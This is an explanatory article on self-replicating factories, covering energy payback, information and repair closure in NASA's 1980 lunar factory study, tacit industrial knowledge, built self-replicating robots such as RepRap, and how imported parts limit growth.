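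Cooperation on this scale is hard to imagine. With 12,367 units working together, they would have to finish a 100-ton factory every 43 minutes and put it to work at once. In a single disc, the units would cover a radius of almost 7 km, and parts from the centre would have to travel that far to building sites at the rim. The team cited a geometrical argument that units packed on a plane can grow exponentially only for as many generations as each unit has sides. After that, interior units have no free side, and growth becomes quadratic. The team replied that transport routes and internal rearrangement could keep the interior productive. Even so, space would run out at about 3 billion units, which would cover the whole Moon. Simple doubling would reach that number after about 32 working years.

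### Solar payback on Earth

On Earth, the energy payback time of commercial solar panels is well studied. The Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany estimates it at around a year in southern Europe and slightly longer in the north. Panels usually last 25 years or more, so wear is a minor problem for them.

An energy payback time of one year limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself. If the factory spent all its energy on new panels and each panel started contributing as soon as it was finished, the number of panels would double in 0.69 years, or about eight months. But the factory also has to copy its mines, smelters and machine tools. If these take twice as much energy as the panels, the doubling time rises to about two years, even if the factory uses no energy for anything else.

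The real limit is probably higher, because analysts calculating payback usually credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which is about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. A factory that ran only on its own panels would have to use electricity where panel makers now burn coal or gas for heat, and this part of the energy could take up to three times as long to recover. Analysts also tend to leave out most of the energy needed to build the panel factories.

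The Moon's surface receives about twice as much sunlight in a year as southern Europe, despite the long nights, because it has no clouds or atmosphere. The same panels would therefore generate as much energy as was used to make them in about six calendar months there, or three months of working time. That would be short enough to allow the NASA team's replication time of one working year, if the factory could make panels from lunar soil with no more energy than manufacturers use on Earth.

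Duckweed also lives on sunlight and can double in two or three days, so these limits are not laws of physics. Solar panels that took much less energy to make would allow much faster replication. A factory on Earth could also burn natural gas. A gas turbine generates as much energy as was used to build it far sooner than a solar panel does, but the factory would have to extract the gas and build wells and pipelines as it grew.

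## Information closure: control, know-how and repair

Information closure covers the stored descriptions, control, diagnosis and repair that a factory needs even when it has its own materials, parts and power. To make a pump shaft, for example, it needs a stored description of the shaft's dimensions and type of steel, and a control system to set the lathe's speed, schedule the job and send the finished shaft to assembly. If the shafts start coming out rough, the factory has to work out whether the tool is blunt, a bearing is loose or the steel is bad, and then fix the problem. If its designers never anticipated the cause, it has to find a remedy that its plans do not contain. The 1980 study quantified the stored description, which is the easiest part to count.

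### How much data the seed needed

In the NASA study's chapter on the lunar factory, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the processor column totals about 16 billion "bits to operate" the subsystems. The memory column totals 272 billion "bits to describe" them, or 34 gigabytes.

| Subsystem | To operate (billion bits) | To describe (billion bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 10 | 100 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 | 40 |
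| Fixed assembly robots | 1 | 10 |
| Mining robots | 0.4–0.7 | 1 |
| Chemical processing | 0.09 | 3.1 |
| Central computer | | 16 |
| Map of the landing site | | 100 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Total | 15.5–15.8 | 272 |

More than a third of the memory holds a map of the ground, made from orbit at one-metre resolution. The map takes up over thirty times as much memory as the whole chemical plant. The processor total is a quantity of data, so it does not show how many calculations per second the factory's computers would have to do.

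*LMF Assembly Sector*, the appendix on how the factory would assemble its parts, explains where the assembly figures come from. The team allowed 10,000 bits per part, about a page of print, or 10 billion bits for the seed's million parts. It then assumed that running the assembly robots takes a tenth of that. The team called the allowance extremely conservative, especially if the seed has only 1,000 different kinds of part. With one page for each kind, the assembly instructions would take little more than a megabyte.

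The team judged what fits on a page by looking at a Ford truck manual and a Chilton car repair manual, both written for people who can already repair cars. Such a manual can cover replacing a gasket and tightening the bolts in one line because the mechanic already knows what a failed gasket looks like, how to scrape off the old one without scratching the metal, and how a bolt feels just before its thread strips. A robot needs this knowledge too, but it isn't in the manual. The estimate therefore measures roughly what one mechanic has to tell another, which is only a small part of what they both know.

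The chapter also gives an upper limit of a trillion bits for the factory's replication program, compared with about 10 billion bits for the human genome and 100 trillion for the human brain. Storage was not a serious obstacle even in 1980, when the team considered trillion-bit memories state of the art. A language model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up nearly thirty times the seed's entire memory, and it would still need the factory's plans.

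### Control and self-diagnosis

The factory's computers only had to control assembly at a modest pace. Assembling a million parts in a year means fitting one every 31 seconds, and a laboratory robot of the time could already assemble 17 parts of a car alternator in 162 seconds, or one every 9.5 seconds.

Checking the work was harder. According to the appendix, machines could inspect a circuit board for visible damage, but a person usually had to verify that it worked. The team considered neither chip testing nor board testing autonomous enough for a self-replicating factory.

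For diagnosis, the chapter draws on work by Richard Laing, one of the team's members, who had shown that a machine can obtain a description of itself by inspection. The factory would then proceed as follows:

1. It inspects a machine and records which components the machine has and how they fit together.
2. It compares this record with the stored description and notes the differences.
3. If the cause is still unclear, it builds one duplicate from each description, runs both and compares their behaviour.
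4. It repairs, rebuilds or scraps the faulty machine.

Comparing a machine with its stored description would find a gear with a missing tooth but not a mistake in the gear's design, because the gear would still match its description. A difference also does not show which version is right. The stored description may be out of date, for example because an earlier repair improved the machine. The chapter allows for this by letting a parent factory add what it has learned to the program it passes on, so one factory's remedy could reach all its descendants, whether or not it was correct.

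Four mobile robots of about a ton each would make the physical repairs. Each would have a crane, two heavy arms, two light arms for precise work and a wide selection of tools. The team based the number of robots on Project Daedalus, a British design for an unbuilt starship, whose ratio of repair robots to machinery implied that one robot could look after 100 tons for a century. They then assigned one robot to each of four production areas. Nobody had yet tried to build a robot that could assemble complete machines from subassemblies, let alone one that could assemble any machine in a factory. According to the appendix, this needed major research before anyone could practically attempt to design the factory.

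Japanese planners of the 1970s also expected maintenance to be automated last. Their programme for "unmanned manufacturing" aimed to have computers running factories by 1980–85, with people maintaining them, and to automate maintenance by 2000–2005. Freitas and Zachary report that the planned factory would have had a crew of ten instead of about 750. The computer-controlled line at Ingersoll-Rand needed three operators and a supervisor per shift, where manual work would have required about 30 operators. In both cases, the workers who remained did the jobs that information closure most depends on.

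### Running the factory from Earth

If the computers proved inadequate, the team's fallback was to have workers on Earth operate the lunar machines by remote control, or to have the on-site computer do the routine work under human supervision. People might also live in the factory. The chapter suggests that it could be inefficient not to keep a few people on site to handle unforeseen problems, and describes humans as "the most compact and efficient general-purpose self-replicating systems" known for certain.

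Remote control gives the factory only partial information closure, even if it has full closure in materials and parts. The usual measures of closure don't account for this. The Tukey Ratio compares masses, and instructions have no mass, so a factory that imports every decision from Earth can still score zero, the best possible result. In a footnote, Freitas and Merkle argue that an economy which produces all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether or not people control it. This definition is reasonable for an engineer who wants cheap solar cells, but it makes self-replication a weaker property than self-sufficiency, because a factory can meet it and still be unable to run without human operators.

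The Moon is close enough for remote control to work. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, and Soviet crews drove two rovers there from Earth in the early 1970s. Fitting parts together is more difficult than driving, because when a part jams, a robotic hand has to react within a fraction of a second. The machines would have to react automatically, and the operators would decide what to do next.

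Staffing becomes a problem as the factory grows. If each repair robot needs one operator around the clock, which takes about five people, the seed needs 20 people for its four robots. After ten working years of simple doubling, there would be 512 units, which would need more than 10,000 people. Better software could let one operator look after many robots, but unless it improves as fast as the factory grows, the staff on Earth has to keep growing too.

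### Whether computer viruses settle the question

Freitas and Merkle consider it proven that artificial systems can achieve full information closure. Their evidence is the tens of thousands of kinds of computer virus and the many artificial organisms that exist only in software, all of which copy themselves with nobody directing them. A self-replicating system's description can also be short, often under a million bits.

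Computer viruses show that the logic of von Neumann's scheme works, since a virus carries complete instructions for making its copy and gets them carried out. But the copy is only data, and every computer already has a command for copying data. The virus also relies on people to design and manufacture the processor, install the operating system and pay for the electricity.

The NASA chapter puts the bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, in the same class as the fuse-inserting robot because the complexity lies in the surroundings. Only the virus's DNA enters the cell, where the bacterium's own machinery reads it and builds new viruses. The team proposed measuring the difficulty of replication by the length of the shortest program that achieves it in given surroundings. A computer virus can be very short because the operating system provides the other functions it needs. Von Neumann's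 cellular replicator, whose parts are already in position, needs roughly a million bits. The team's upper estimate for a factory that starts from raw soil is a million times higher.

Information closure also includes repair and adaptation, and computer viruses are poor at both. When a software company fixes the flaw that a virus exploits, the virus usually can't spread on the patched computers until somebody rewrites it. Artificial organisms adapt better because some of them mutate, and the variants that copy themselves best take over. This works in software because millions of failed copies use few resources. A factory that made random changes to its acid plant would probably fail before it found a useful one.

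Bacteria would have been a stronger example, although they evolved rather than being engineered. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 9 million bits of DNA, which it uses to run its chemistry, make its parts and repair much of the damage it suffers. A physical replicator can therefore have information closure with very little stored data. But the bacterium relies heavily on physical processes to assemble its parts. Proteins mostly fold into shape without instructions and drift into contact in water, whereas a machine has to pick up a steel shaft and move it into place.

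### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some knowledge about production, called tacit knowledge, exists only in the habits of the people who do the work, so a factory cannot store it by adding memory. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how much the need for such knowledge hinders self-sufficient AI. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*.

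Lee asks the reader to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine. Other industries have similar knowledge, and an AI system that took over production would need all of it.

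Smaller losses of this kind have happened. The United States made a classified material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads until 1989, then shut down the plant. When it needed more in the 2000s, few records of the process remained and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left, according to a 2009 Government Accountability Office report. The government spent $69 million on the resulting production problems. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of what they knew would have left this out.

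Know-how can also fail to transfer while the people who have it are still working. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new Canadian type of carbon dioxide laser, related to the one the NASA team wanted for its factory. He found that no laboratory succeeded using published information alone. Those that got a laser to work had been in contact with people who already had one. TSMC also relied on direct contact for its first plant in Arizona, sending hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training.

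Intel has used a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new chip plant reproduces everything at the original that might affect the process, whether or not anyone knows why it matters. A self-replicating factory could do the same, and since it has to copy itself anyway, this seems to be the most promising way around the problem of tacit knowledge. Laing's self-inspection would also detect modifications missing from the stored plans. But exact copying would not have prevented the Fogbank failure, because the ingredients had changed. A self-replicating factory faces the same risk whenever a copy uses a new deposit.

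Cotra has two replies to Lee. The first is that AI companies will already have trained their systems on the tasks themselves, because automating a Taiwanese technician's work is profitable. The AI would then retain the workers' knowledge after they vanished. Lee doubts that the profits are so clear. He expects that plants have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines when something goes wrong. If he is right, the remaining knowledge concerns rare events, which provide the fewest examples to learn from. The interviewer, Clara Collier, also points out that companies have less reason to train AI on the many obscure products that chip-making depends on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover these, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once.

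Her second reply is that AI may become so good at learning that it doesn't need the missing knowledge. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The Fogbank case partly supports her, since the engineers eventually rediscovered the process, but it took them years, even with the rest of American industry available to help.

How much faster an AI could be depends on what takes up the time. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the plant, so a team that changes the whole process and waits for finished chips gets about four attempts a year. The team can try many variations in parallel and test single steps in days. A more intelligent experimenter would need fewer attempts but could not shorten a furnace cycle. Cotra expects self-sufficient AI much sooner than Lee does, partly because she is confident that AI would learn quickly.

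### AI in charge of physical work

AI has made clear progress in controlling equipment that already works. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system run a distillation column in a chemical plant for 35 days. The system had learned by trial and error in a simulator. It took over valves that conventional controllers could not manage and that experienced operators had been adjusting by hand. This is a small example of Cotra's first reply, because the system acquired a skill that had depended on the operators' judgement. However, it controlled only one column, and people maintained the pumps and valves.

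Laboratories have gone further in letting AI decide what to try. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to make protein production cheaper. The model designed each round of experiments, the laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds, the companies tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%. They tested only one protein, and people still handled the reagents and improved the procedures. The experiment supports Cotra's second reply, but in a field where one round takes hours or days and thousands of trials fit on a few hundred plastic plates, and few steps in heavy industry are as easy to repeat.

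Robots have started to recover from their own mistakes. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, published a method in which a robot learns first from demonstrations, then from its own successes and failures as it practises and from the corrections people make. On some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry, this more than doubled the amount of work done and roughly halved the failure rate. In one test the robot made coffee for 13 hours. Recovering from a mistake during a task, such as dropping a cup, does not show that a robot can find out why the coffee machine has stopped heating or replace a motor in another robot's arm.

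Lee regards repair as one of the main obstacles. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose delivery robots already worked well on a university campus. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee is not sure why, but suspects it has to do with reliability and the human labour needed to maintain them. He also says that specialised robots often do 90% of a job while a person brings them parts or fixes them when they break. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, in which case better AI would solve much of the problem.

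The two agree that AI could direct people before robots could replace them. Workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do at each step. This reverses the NASA team's remote control, in which people directed machines. The factory would no longer depend on people for know-how, but it would still need them for physical repairs.

A rough calculation shows why the rare faults matter. Lee's example of an impractical robot is one whose elbow motor wears out after a week. Suppose each of the four repair robots in the lunar seed breaks down once a week, and the others can fix it 95% of the time. One breakdown in 20 is then final, so a robot lasts 20 weeks on average, and the factory has to build about ten replacements in a working year. At a ton each, these take up a tenth of its output. If the robots can fix 99% of the faults, the replacements fall to about two tons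 a year. The factory could keep up with either rate, as long as the faults strike one robot at a time. A fault that affects all four and that none of them can diagnose, such as a bad batch of lubricant, would stop repairs until someone outside worked out what was wrong.

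## How much of themselves built machines have made

The repair robots of 1980 were never built, but engineers have built several machines that copy at least part of themselves. The NASA team's four phases provide a scale for comparing them. In Phase A, a machine assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and in Phase B it also makes useful products. In Phase C it starts from industrial feedstock, and in Phase D from raw minerals.

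### Wooden blocks and model trains

In the late 1950s, the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made wooden blocks of two kinds, A and B, that could hook together. Loose blocks stayed separate when someone shook them in a tray. If the tray also held a hooked pair, the pair tilted the blocks next to it so that they hooked together in the same order, AB or BA. Shaking produced more copies of the pair until the loose blocks ran out. The chemist Homer Jacobson did something similar with a model railway. Two carriages, a "head" and a "tail", stood on a siding and switched the points so that another head and tail from the main loop lined up on the next siding.

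Both devices copied an arrangement of two parts. People had made the parts for this purpose, and the shaking or the track supplied the energy. Neither reached Phase A, which requires a robot that follows a program and passes it on.

### Robots assembled from modules

*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) reviews later robots. Moses's 2002 machine was made of 16 kinds of snap-together parts and moved a gripper along three perpendicular axes. It could build a copy of itself from a supply of these parts, but it needed help to finish because its frame was too flexible.

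In *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system*, Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian (2003) claimed to have built the first fully autonomous self-replicating robot. According to Freitas and Merkle, the robot and its replicas each consisted of four complex units: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. Assembly took 135 seconds and relied on three assembly stations that the researchers had provided.

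Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005) of Cornell University presented a robot made of four identical stacked cubes in *Self-reproducing machines*. Weiss reported in *Science News* that each cube contains a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets. The cube's two halves swivel against each other. The robot bends over and sets its top cube on the table, then picks up new cubes from feeding stations and stacks them on the first. It can't reach over another robot of its own height, so the unfinished copy helps by standing itself up. One copy takes two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. The experimenters refilled the feeding stations, and the cubes drew power from contacts in the table.

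The Johns Hopkins robot of 2003 and the Cornell robot both belong in Phase A, but they do only the easiest part of it. A robot of four modules needs just three connections, while the lunar seed would have had about a million parts. The Cornell robot does not copy its program, because every cube already contains the complete program. The university's account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes a single generation, so it does not report a Fertility Test, though a copy identical to its parent should pass one. Hod Lipson, who led the work, regards self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the surroundings, much as a rabbit replicates well in a forest but very badly in deep space.

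Suthakorn and Chirikjian acknowledged that a truly self-replicating robot would have to assemble all its subsystems from the most basic components. They worked towards this with a robot's control circuit and reported the first electromechanical version of copying by self-inspection, a method Laing had studied in theory. Lee and Chirikjian (2007) then built a robot that assembles six simpler subsystems into an exact working replica of itself. They recommended using many simple parts rather than a few complex modules, which shifts work from the people who supply the parts to the robot.

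### RepRap

The RepRap 3D printer makes parts, and people assemble them. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath started the project in 2004 and gave the designs away. In *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, Bowyer (2006) expected a successful version to be a von Neumann universal constructor.

The printer melts a plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers through a half-millimetre nozzle. This takes very little force, so the machine does not need the heavy cast base of a milling machine, which would be hard to copy. The developers rejected every printing method that needs a laser because they thought a printer was unlikely to be able to make one.

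Jones and colleagues also question whether a replicator on Earth should aim for full closure. Nearly all organisms depend on other species, and Bowyer modelled RepRap on flowers, which reward bees with nectar for pollinating them. People assemble the machine, which takes dexterity, and in return it prints things they want. This is a sensible way to spread a machine among people, but it gives up closure in assembly from the start.

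The first production model, Darwin, got its plastic parts from a commercial machine in 2007. A Darwin then printed the plastic parts for a second one, except for a belt tensioner that the new machine made for itself on 29 May 2008. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009), a thesis on Darwin's mechanical design, reports about 100 hours of printing, about 20 hours of assembly by hand, and a total cost of about £300. Errors need not build up over the generations, because the builder can measure each new machine with calipers, which Darwin does not make, and adjust it until it is as accurate as its parent.

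The builder of a RepRap buys every part that isn't printed plastic, including steel rods, screws, a fibreboard base, toothed belts, motors, circuit boards, cable, a brass nozzle and heating wire. The machine also needs plastic filament, a computer and about 60 watts of electricity. RepRap therefore does a small part of Phase C without having passed Phase A.

### How the score depends on the measure

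Fasteners make up 73% of Darwin's parts and printed parts only 13%. Leaving out the nuts, bolts and washers raises the printed share to 13 out of 27, or 48%, the figure the project usually gives. Sells preferred counting parts to weighing them because each part is a distinct element of the design. Sells also thought it fair to leave out fasteners because glue could replace most of them, though the glue would still come from outside.

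The table compares Darwin with Mendel, the second version. The last two rows are estimates based on the volume of printed parts (1,200 ml for Darwin and 1,110 ml for Mendel). They assume solid polylactic acid, one of the plastics the project used, at 1.24 g per ml and €25 per kilogram.

| Printed share of the machine | Darwin | Mendel |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts, with fasteners | 13% | – |
| Number of parts, without fasteners | 48% | 48% |
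| Mass (14 kg and 7 kg in total) | 11% | 20% |
| Cost of materials (€500 and €350 in total) | 7% | 10% |

Mendel contains slightly less printed plastic than Darwin, but the plastic's share of its mass is almost twice as high because the rest of the machine is much lighter. Most printed parts are partly hollow, so the true shares by mass are probably somewhat lower. The cost row also overstates how much of themselves the machines make, since the builder has to buy the plastic.

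The count also treats a complete circuit board as one part. If splitting the boards into chips, resistors and other components added as many parts as the machine prints, the 48% would fall to about 32%. Small design changes can raise the percentage. Some users brought it to 57% by replacing Mendel's ball bearings with plain ones.

### Predictions and results

Sells expected the count to reach 67% after about a year of further work, mainly by replacing fasteners with glue, and 94% after another two years or so of work on print heads for resin, metal alloy and flexible plastic. The rest would include the motors, chips, cables and heating wire, which Sells left to the far future. A printer could score 94% and still be unable to make any of the parts that move or control it. According to RepRap's website, the share is 70%, and future versions will make their own circuitry, which the project has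 tried in experiments, but not their own chips.

Sells also compared a moulding machine that produces 10,000 combs an hour with a machine that makes one comb and one copy of itself a day. If every copy does the same, the copies overtake the moulding machine after 18 days. RepRap did seem to spread quickly at first. Jones and colleagues counted four machines at the start of 2008 and estimated about 4,500 two and a half years later, a doubling time of about three months. But they could not tell how many had come from other RepRaps, because companies were selling kits for similar printers with laser-cut parts. According to Hackaday's *Getting It Right By Getting It Wrong* (2016), only a tiny fraction of owners print other printers, and mass-produced machines cost much less.

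### Printed motors and circuits

Motors are the largest gap between RepRap and a printer that could make all its moving parts. Ellery's group has printed the magnetic core of a motor from plastic filled with iron powder, using ordinary copper wire for the coils. In a filament that is half iron by weight, the iron takes up only about a seventh of the volume. A core made from it carries much less magnetic flux than one of solid steel, so the motor is weaker for the same current. The experiments support Ellery's case for printing much of a motor's bulk, but they did not print the wire, which Sells also considered one of the hardest parts to print.

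In 2024, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed complete solenoids (coils around a magnetic core) from several materials in one process. The same laboratory printed simple logic circuits from plastic containing copper particles, without any semiconductor. These circuits perform far worse than silicon but might be enough to regulate a motor's speed. The printers still ran on conventional motors and chips, so this work too covers only part of Phase C.

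### Robots that grow by adding modules

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) returned to ready-made modules in *Robot metabolism*. Lipson, by then at Columbia University, was a co-author. Each module is a 280-gram bar that can lengthen from 28 to 43 cm, with batteries, motors, a microcontroller and a magnetic connector at each end. Six bars crawled together into a flat shape, which dropped off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar to use as a walking stick and became about two thirds faster on a slope. In another experiment, it shed a "dead" bar and replaced it with one it had found.

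A robot could also help another form. It reached down through a slot with its walking stick and lifted one corner of a flat shape while the bars below moved into place. This worked in three of the last ten attempts. The result was a tetrahedron of six bars with no walking stick of its own.

An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, no tetrahedron formed. The researchers built the bars from off-the-shelf components, and the materials for each bar cost more than $200. Their definition of robot metabolism allows robots to receive energy and ready-made robot parts, so the robots need not manufacture anything. The work advances growth and repair, but it stays within Phase A and depends on an operator. Suthakorn and colleagues had claimed to do without one 22 years earlier.

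### Company plans for robots that build robots

Factories already use robots to build robots. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has done so for decades, in plants that also depend on suppliers and human staff. In 2025, two American makers of humanoid robots, Apptronik and Figure, announced plans to put their robots to work on the lines that produce them. The phrase "robots building robots" gives little indication of closure, because it would apply even to a humanoid that carries boxes or tightens screws on its own production line. If people did the rest of the work, such a line could make robots and other products and still fall short of Phase B.

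Elon Musk has made a much larger claim for Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. In a post of 3 February 2026, reproduced by Finviz (2026), he predicted that Optimus would become the first von Neumann machine and could build a civilisation unaided on any suitable planet. To do this it would have to complete Phase D and also have closure in energy and information, whereas von Neumann's kinematic machine only had to assemble ready-made parts. In an earlier post, Musk had called Optimus "the Von Neumann probe", which the news site Teslarati took to mean that Optimus robots could one day produce each other. Neither post explains how the robots would make their motors or chips. Two weeks before the February post, Musk had warned that production would start slowly (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*).

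### Combining assembly with manufacture

Without human workers, these machines have got no further than Phase A, which they reached using only a handful of complex modules. Jones and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet made a machine that copies itself from raw materials without assistance, and none of the later demonstrations comes close to doing so. The step from Phase B to Phase C has been difficult because a system must make its parts as well as assemble them.

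A robot arm that could assemble RepRap from its kit would save the 20 hours of human work, but it would probably lower the printed share of the system's parts. The arm would become part of the system, which would then have to copy it too, and RepRap cannot make the arm's motors, gearboxes and sensors.

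## How an imported share limits growth

A RepRap owner can print the plastic parts for a second machine in a few days but still has to order its motors and chips. The number of printers can therefore grow only as fast as other people supply the motors and chips. A lunar factory that imports its bearings is limited in the same way, and the size of the effect follows from the definition of closure.

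Let c be closure by mass, the share of each new machine that the factory makes from local material. The rest, 1 − c, is imported, so one ton of imports is enough for 1/(1 − c) tons of machinery. That comes to 10 tons at 90% closure, 25 tons at 96% (Friedman's factor for lunar solar cells) and 100 tons at 99%. The last few percent make the most difference, since going from 90% to 91% adds about one ton of machinery per ton of imports, while going from 98% to 99% adds 50.

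Suppose a factory at 96% closure grows from 100 tons to 100,000. It has to import 4% of the 99,900 tons it adds, or about 4,000 tons, and half of that goes into the last doubling. Replacing worn-out machines requires more imports. If the factory doubles every year and a tenth of its machinery wears out each year, total imports rise to about 4,600 tons. If it doubles only every five years, they rise to about 6,900 tons, because more machines wear out during the longer growth period.

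A high multiplier does not by itself make local production worthwhile. According to the National Space Society (NSS), an American space advocacy group, a 1979 General Dynamics study found that the Moon could supply 90% of the material for solar power satellites, but that the scheme would be cost-effective only if it produced more than 30 of them.

### Fixed imports give linear growth

If shipments bring m tons of parts a year, the factory can add at most m / (1 − c) tons of machinery a year, however large it is. A small factory cannot use the whole shipment, so the limit has no effect at first. Once the factory is big enough to use all of it, growth becomes linear.

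The table shows this for a 100-ton factory that could double every year and receives up to 40 tons of imports a year. The figures leave out wear and assume that the factory does not store what it cannot use.

| Closure | Most it can add per year (tons) | Mass after 5 years (tons) | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 1,600 | 3,600 | 7,600 |
| 96% | 1,000 | 2,600 | 7,600 | 17,600 |
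| 99% | 4,000 | 3,200 | 22,400 | 62,400 |
| 99.9% | 40,000 | 3,200 | 91,200 | 491,200 |
| 100% | no limit | 3,200 | 102,400 | 104,857,600 |

For the first nine years, a factory with 99.9% closure grows exactly as fast as one with full closure. After twenty years, it is about 200 times smaller than the fully closed factory. Early growth is therefore a poor indicator of whether a factory has full closure.

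Wear eventually stops even linear growth. If machines last L years on average, the factory stops growing when replacing worn-out machines uses up all the imports, at a mass of m × L / (1 − c). If machines last ten years, the factory at 96% closure can never exceed 10,000 tons. This limit would be higher if the factory could salvage imported parts from worn-out machines, which seems plausible for chips but less so for bearings.

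Exponential growth can continue at partial closure if imports grow as fast as the factory. This is easy while the factory is tiny compared with the economy that supplies it. In the long run, though, the factory can't grow faster than its imports. If shipments grow by 3% a year, the factory will eventually grow by 3% a year too, even if its machines could copy themselves in a month.

Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, proposes a factory that imports its most complicated machinery and still grows exponentially, along with its crew. After about 50 doublings, Shubov expects 10¹⁹ tons of structures and machinery around the Sun. If 1% of this came from Earth, imports would total 10¹⁷ tons, or 5 million times the 20 billion tons of material that Freitas and Gilbreath give as the throughput of all the world's industry in 1972. Shubov expects the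 colonies to make almost all their machinery themselves by the later stages, but even an imported share of one part in a million would equal 500 years of industrial throughput at the 1972 rate.

### What happens when shipments stop

Freitas and Merkle point out that a partially closed system fails to replicate if any vital input does not arrive. A stock of parts only postpones the failure. If imports end when a factory at closure c has S tons of imported parts in store, it can build another S / (1 − c) tons of machinery. Ten tons of parts are enough for 100 tons of machinery at 90% closure and for 10,000 tons at 99.9%.

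The difference in time is much smaller. For a 100-ton factory that doubles every year, the stock lasts one year at 90% closure and between six and seven years at 99.9%. Cutting the imported share by a factor of 100 adds less than six years because the factory uses parts faster as it grows. After the stock runs out, the existing machines can keep running until their imported parts fail. The factory could keep building if it found a substitute, such as plain bearings for ball bearings, but that would mean the missing part was not indispensable.

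A finite stock of imported parts can be enough for a project that has an end. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen 2023) simulates a project in which a single rocket carries a base station, four robots and several thousand circuit boards to an asteroid. Over twelve years, the robots build about 3,000 more robots, making the bodies and legs from local material and fitting the imported boards. They also build more than 23,500 simpler machines, which follow mechanical programs and use no advanced electronics. The boards limit the number of robots, but the project needs no more once the station is complete. Almost nine tenths of the machines need no boards, so the shipment supports more machines than it would if each one had a computer.

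### Metzger's model of rising closure

A factory with fixed imports can also keep growing exponentially if its closure rises enough to halve the imported share each time the factory doubles. A share that starts at 4% would have to fall to about 0.004% after ten doublings.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, modelled a lunar industry that raises its closure over time. They accept that nearly full closure is much easier to reach than full closure, but argue that imports become unaffordable as the industry grows, even if it imports only chips. They propose starting with a set of machines too simple to copy itself and having each generation build a more capable one.

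The first generation has a mass of 7.7 tons and comes entirely from Earth. It consists of a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth control remotely. These machines make the second generation from poor alloys, so it has to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. In later generations, the materials improve first and the most difficult electronics come last.

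| Generation | What the industry can make | Target for electronics made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | None |
| 2 | The same, in larger quantities | None |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals, crude electronic components | Small |
| 3 | More chemicals, circuit boards without chips | 90% |
| 4 | Advanced materials, lithography machines that use imported chips | 95% |
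| 5 | Chips and complete robots | 99% |
| 6 | Everything it needs | 100% |

Electronics make up 390 of the first generation's 5,675 kg, or about 7%, excluding the power station. An industry that imported all its electronics and nothing else would have 93% closure, and each ton of imports would support about 15 tons of machinery. If it made 90% of its electronics locally, a ton of imports would support about 150 tons, and at 99%, about 1,500.

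Metzger and colleagues ran the model at two speeds, with a new generation every two years. At full speed, the industry reaches 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots after a total of 41 tons has landed. At half speed, it reaches only 156 tons and 60 robots, but needs just 12 tons landed, including the original 7.7. The slower industry stays near 100 tons until it achieves full closure, and only then grows rapidly. It needs fewer imports because it builds less machinery while closure is low, when each ton requires the most imported parts. Growing this way delays the industry by about eight years.

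At a constant 96% closure, 40,000 tons of machinery would have required about 1,600 tons of imports instead of 41. Metzger and colleagues estimate that each ton landed near a lunar pole requires four tons in low Earth orbit. Importing 1,600 tons would therefore have required launching 6,400 tons into low Earth orbit, more than the roughly 5,000 tons that Freitas and Gilbreath counted for all launches from 1959 to about 1980.

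The model shows how valuable rising closure would be, but not whether the industry could achieve it, because the percentages for electronics are inputs, which the researchers call targets. They propose slowing growth if the industry misses those targets. In the slower case, the whole industry weighs less than one of today's 180-ton EUV lithography machines, so it would have to make its chips with far simpler equipment. The researchers expect its early chips to have fewer transistors than those made on Earth.

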